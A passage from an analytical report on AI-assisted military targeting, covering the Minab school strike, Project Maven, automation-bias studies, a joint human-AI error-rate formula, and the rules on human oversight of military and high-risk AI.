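Bloomberg's account deserves more weight than the early denials because it came six months later and from people involved in the review. But its sources were anonymous too, and officers who had skipped a check could have found it convenient to blame their trust in software. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon "blames AI", overstates the finding. In Bloomberg's account, overreliance on AI was one of several failures, along with old intelligence and staff cuts, and a person still had to approve the strike.

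Bloomberg's account is also hard to reconcile with CNN's. The New Arab describes the warnings that commanders bypassed as embedded in the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. If that platform was Maven, or if Maven displayed the same warnings, it is odd that staff were waiting for Maven to flag old data. Both accounts could be true if the warnings stayed in the databases and never appeared in Maven, or if the commanders who saw the warnings were not the people who relied on Maven. The unpublished report may settle this.

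Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. The first statement may accurately describe the company's duties, but it supports the complaint about overreliance, because some Maven users apparently thought the software performed a check that Palantir did not consider part of its job.

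In Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), Natali Gbele, a doctoral researcher in international law at LMU Munich, rejects the choice between human error and AI as explanations for the strike. She starts from the legal duty to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Verification involves collecting, analysing and classifying information, and software can influence each step before a commander decides. The software can spread an old error quickly, and automation bias can discourage people from questioning the result. She concludes that having a person make the final decision is not enough, and that commanders must also verify the reliability of the AI system itself.

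She wrote in April, before Bloomberg's investigation, and said that Maven's role at Minab was unconfirmed. Her general point has held up well. The time people have to check targets depends partly on how many the software helps them produce, so the software can contribute to mistakes made in haste.

Still, some of the causes seem to have mattered more than others. A correct label would have taken the school off the list, whatever software officers used. If they had heeded the warnings and looked at a recent image, they would very probably have seen the painted walls and sports field and spared the school. It is less certain that removing Maven would have saved it. Staff could hardly have prepared so many targets so quickly without Maven and might have left out a low-priority site, but they could also have copied the same wrong entry onto a shorter list. The evidence for the old label is also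 stronger than the evidence for overreliance, because anyone can compare the satellite images, while the evidence for overreliance comes only from people describing an unpublished review.

Calling the error human does not excuse it either. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the strike violated the laws of war and "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". It notes that US forces had improved their targeting in recent years by requiring several intelligence sources and confirmation that each target was military.

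### More AI, used as a check

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a September Bloomberg report, describes dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military has added more publicly available information, which could include the kind of website and business listing that revealed the Minab school. It has also strengthened the rules for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

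Such a check could be much more useful than a warning about the age of an entry. In the earlier example, ten of 1,000 old entries are now civilian. If the software caught nine of the ten and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, it would flag about 59 sites, nine of them civilian. Analysts could examine all 59 in about 30 hours, compared with 500 hours for the whole list. But the tenth civilian site would have no flag, and an officer who trusts the new check might look at that site less carefully than before.

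The US military has not published figures on how often the new checks catch errors or raise false alarms. A later strike also provides little evidence of how well they work. On 1 September an explosion at a wedding in the Iranian town of Kuhestak killed five civilians. The letter from Crow's office cites a Washington Post report that US forces were probably responsible and that one of six weapons aimed at a nearby communications site had missed. If so, the failure was in hitting the target rather than identifying it.

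Maven still cannot correct the military's official intelligence databases. If it finds that a base has become a school, a person has to get that finding into the database, which is the step that failed after the analyst's discovery in 2019. A commander under pressure may also be able to bypass the new flags, as commanders reportedly bypassed the old warnings. It is not publicly known who is allowed to approve a strike on a target that has not been refreshed, or whether that person has to record the reason.

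## How far the record applies to AI-enabled decision systems

After the Minab strike, US Central Command expanded the AI checks in its targeting software. The accuracy of those checks is not enough to predict how often officers will attack the wrong building, because officers will accept some wrong recommendations and reject some correct ones.

### The error rate of people and software together

Suppose a program recommends an answer and a person either accepts it or replaces it. Let e be the program's error rate, c the share of its errors that the person catches and corrects, and o the share of its correct outputs that the person replaces with wrong ones. The final answer is wrong if the program errs and the person misses it, or if the program is right and the person overrides it. The joint error rate is therefore

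e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o.

With e = 5%, c = 60% and o = 3%, this is

0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0200 + 0.0285 = 4.85%.

The program has a 5% error rate, so it makes 500 errors in 10,000 decisions. The person corrects 300 of them but adds 285 new ones, which lowers the error rate only to 4.85%.

Review reduces the error rate only if people correct more errors than they add, which means ec > (1 − e)o, or

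o < ec / (1 − e).

In the example, the limit is 3.16%, so an o of 3% is just low enough. The table shows what happens when the program or the reviewers change.

| Program's error rate (e) | Errors caught (c) | Correct outputs replaced (o) | Joint error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 3% | 10.40% |
| 5% | 60% | 3% | 4.85% |
| 5% | 30% | 3% | 6.35% |
| 1% | 60% | 3% | 3.37% |

The same reviewers nearly halve the errors of a poor program but more than triple those of a very good one. However, the formula weights all errors equally. Wrongly cancelling an attack on an empty barracks does far less harm than wrongly approving one on a school, so reviewers who raise the overall error rate could still save lives.

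Testing an AI program alone does not show how often its human reviewers succeed. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a method for evaluating AI agents before deployment, therefore treats that rate as something to measure or state as an assumption. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a result from that work in which two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when they worked alone. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

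Reviewers' performance can also change with the program's. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A better program may therefore lower c. If an officer approves everything unread, c and o are both zero, and the joint error rate equals the program's. Hawley thought poorly trained Patriot crews had much the same effect.

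### When people accept or override AI advice

A meta-analysis of 106 studies, also cited in *READY or Not*, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The better of the two was sometimes the AI, so this doesn't mean that AI made people worse.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes an early test with a military task, a survey experiment run in 2022. The experiment gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of the tail. Participants then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz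 and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But these figures include switches to correct answers as well as wrong ones, so they measure how much the advice influenced people rather than how often it misled them.

In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong and the aircraft's features were visible enough to check, cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public group. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when the adviser, human or AI, was described as well tested.

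Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets also took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar. The study reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time. That figure looks too high because, judging by the number of trials, it appears to include people who had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch.

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang et al., 2024) found that a system that recommends where to divert could mislead professional pilots. The study put 32 pilots in four groups of eight. In one scenario, the destination airport closed and the system recommended Hanover without taking traffic into account, although Hanover was already running out of capacity. Six of the eight pilots who received recommendations chose Hanover without considering traffic, compared with one of the eight who had no AI help. The other two pilots who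 received recommendations did consider traffic, and both had ignored the recommendations and worked out their own options first.

The groups were small, but the mistake resembles what reportedly happened before Minab, when some staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence and it did not. The pilots weren't under time pressure, so haste can't explain their mistake. A version that highlighted possible problems at each airport during normal flight, without recommending an airport, misled four of eight pilots. A version that also made recommendations misled three. Neither result differed significantly from the result without AI.

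Experienced people catch more of an AI's errors, but they can still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the rates were 79.7% and 19.8%. In the formula, c was therefore about 46% for the very experienced group and 20% for the inexperienced group. The suggestions were wrong unusually often, so these rates may not hold in a hospital.

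Fatigue can affect people's judgement of their own work before it affects the work itself. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) had 36 active-duty US personnel search sonar images for threats on the sea floor while they stayed awake for more than 24 hours. An imperfect program marked possible targets. The searchers' accuracy did not decline, but they trusted the program less and their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. The military uses such confidence ratings to decide what to send to investigate a threat. The only session without the program took place while everyone was fresh, so the study can't show whether the program prevented a decline in accuracy.

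Some recent results are more encouraging. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checking court cases with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes and generally did better than people or the assistant alone. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams with two AI advisers answered 81.7% of quiz questions correctly, compared with just over a third for people alone and about three quarters for the best AI on each question. Only 7.7% of the teams' final answers differed from what both advisers had suggested.

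People find it harder to add anything on questions that are difficult for the AI, which are the ones a designer would most want to send to a person. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions it got right. On the 76 it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

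The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. A pilot who enters false wind data to save keystrokes is also avoiding extra work.

### Early AI-assisted strikes in Somalia

There is much less evidence from real operations. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation published by Airwars and The Intercept in November, examined US strikes in Somalia before and after the military introduced Maven's early image-recognition software there in December 2017. The deaths per strike below are calculated from the figures summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

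| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from one in seven to one in five, but with so few strikes, that change could easily be due to chance.

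Maven was meant to find more targets faster, so it may have contributed to the extra strikes. But shortly before it arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". To strike there, commanders no longer needed near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would be unharmed. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. Any of these changes could have increased civilian deaths without AI.

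The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders can't compare strikes with and without it. The Intercept's headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is accurate about the timing but does not establish a cause. Shabibi's conclusion that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm is more defensible. Even if accuracy improved, total harm might not have fallen. With 153 strikes instead of 64, the rate of wrongful strikes would have had to fall by 58% to keep their number the same.

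Shabibi also describes an attack in Syria in 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and badly injured a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. The commander had to judge who was in the vehicle, so even if Barakat was right, the detection would have counted as a success in a test of the software's ability to detect vehicles.

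### How workarounds can corrupt the data

Developers can monitor a learning system, and sometimes retrain it, using records of what people did with its output. Workarounds can make those records misleading.

Suppose a program makes 4,000 recommendations, with the same error and override rates as in the first example. Staff are meant to review them all, but under pressure they begin approving half unread.

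| | Staff review everything | Staff approve half unread |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 120 | 60 |
| Errors approved | 80 | 140 |
| Correct outputs replaced with wrong ones | 114 | 57 |
| Total overrides | 234 | 117 |

A manager who tracks overrides will see them fall by half and may conclude that the program has improved, although only the staff's behaviour has changed. If developers treat every approved answer as correct, they will train the next version on 140 errors instead of 80. The overrides aren't reliable training data either, because nearly half of them replaced a correct answer.

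Other workarounds add false information to the data or leave true information out. A model trained on flight-computer entries would learn from tailwinds that pilots had invented. One trained on AirAsia's defect log would count 22 failures of the rudder limiter as one. A model that predicts F-35 faults could miss whatever mechanics keep in their own spreadsheets.

Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, recommend feeding operators' experience back into military AI software. That could help if the system recorded whether someone had examined each recommendation and, if they rejected it, why. Independent reviewers could also assess a random sample of cases without seeing the program's answers. None of the investigations described so far traced an accident to corrupted training data, so the danger of such corruption is an inference from how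 these systems learn.

### Arguments for and against using the older record

Christianson and Herdt, both serving US officers, and Cooke argue that the Boeing 737 MAX crashes are a warning for military AI, although MCAS, the flight-control software involved, was not AI. They wrongly blame "erroneous code" for the dives, but their comparison still works. Boeing relied on pilots to correct software they knew little about, and an armed force could rely on its people to do the same with a learned model.

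People working with AI also use familiar shortcuts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which 36 people oversaw an AI that wrote code. They were confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of specific faults. AirAsia's mechanics similarly relied on a standard test that an intermittent fault could pass. Handovers will also matter, as they did on the Gettysburg, whether or not the equipment uses machine learning.

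One of the four main objections to relying on the older cases is that learned systems can change with each update. An operator who has spent months learning where a model fails may find that the next version fails elsewhere, and the old figures for c and o may no longer apply. The difference from older systems is partly one of degree, since the McCain's steering software also changed often enough that the controls varied from ship to ship.

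Learned systems also fail less predictably. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a paper from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, points out that conventional automation does exactly what its programmers specified if its inputs are stable, and that a specialist can explain its code. Airbus could have listed the effects of pulling each circuit breaker on an A320, but nobody can write an equally complete guide to a large neural network's mistakes. According to Bot Mutiny, the first Maven models detected less than 30% of objects in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10%. Such unpredictability makes it harder for operators to gain the specific knowledge that helped Petrov and the Qantas crew.

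A third difference is that some AI systems explain themselves in fluent language. People silence alarms that sound for no reason, but a plausible explanation gives them little reason to work around the system, so the more likely failure may be that they accept what it says. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but reports finding no direct test of it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

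The last objection is that the AI may be better than the people checking it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so physicians with access gained only a small part of its advantage. In most of the older cases that went well, a person recognised that a machine was wrong. As machines improve, such cases become a poorer guide to what people should usually do. If a machine is wrong 1% of the time and reviewers catch 60% of its errors, review reduces the joint error rate only if reviewers replace fewer than 0.61% of its correct answers with wrong ones.

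Some experts will resist giving up that control. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, experienced controllers hesitated to accept AI solutions, partly because they felt the algorithms didn't fully capture their strategies. Students were more open to the AI solutions. The controllers may be right about the algorithms, but a habit of rejecting good advice would raise o.

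These objections weaken the older record's lessons about individual operators more than its lessons about organisations. It may be unwise to encourage a reviewer to overrule a very accurate model as freely as the Qantas crew questioned their computer. But however accurate the model is, organisations still need to record faults, pass them on to the next shift and give people time to do the checks they are responsible for. There is still little newer evidence from daily service in civil aviation. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the tools controllers use predict flight paths and conflicts but don't suggest what to do.

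### What the rules require of human oversight

US policy on military AI calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard associated with the Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, defends the standard's flexibility because direct human control is sometimes more dangerous. For example, F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier because the flight computer is more reliable.

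She is right that a person's presence guarantees little, but the flexible standard doesn't specify how much time or evidence a person needs. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado consented to the launch. The directive is also about weapons, whereas Maven recommends targets that people attack by other means. In November 2026, governments at the United Nations were deciding whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons, but according to Bot Mutiny, the UN definition would also leave out Maven because it covers only systems that both select and strike a target.

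The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, addresses automation bias more explicitly. It urges states to train personnel to understand what a system can and can't do and to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". Such training could raise c, though it would not help an officer who understands the risk but has no time to check.

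Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems into six levels by how much they do on their own, from software that supports people's work to an AI that runs everything and that nobody can override. The EUROCONTROL paper places the critical step in the middle, between an AI that completes tasks on request and one that takes the initiative and negotiates with its human colleagues. The paper adds 165 design requirements, which cover training and the organisation as well as the equipment. Developers have tried these requirements on three prototypes.

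The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that people overseeing high-risk AI systems be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.

The Act also comes closest to dealing with workarounds. It requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which includes uses outside the system's intended purpose that result from predictable human behaviour. A provider could reasonably read this as a duty to find out what staff will do when the approved method is too slow. But the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes and leaves most requirements for aircraft to separate aviation law.
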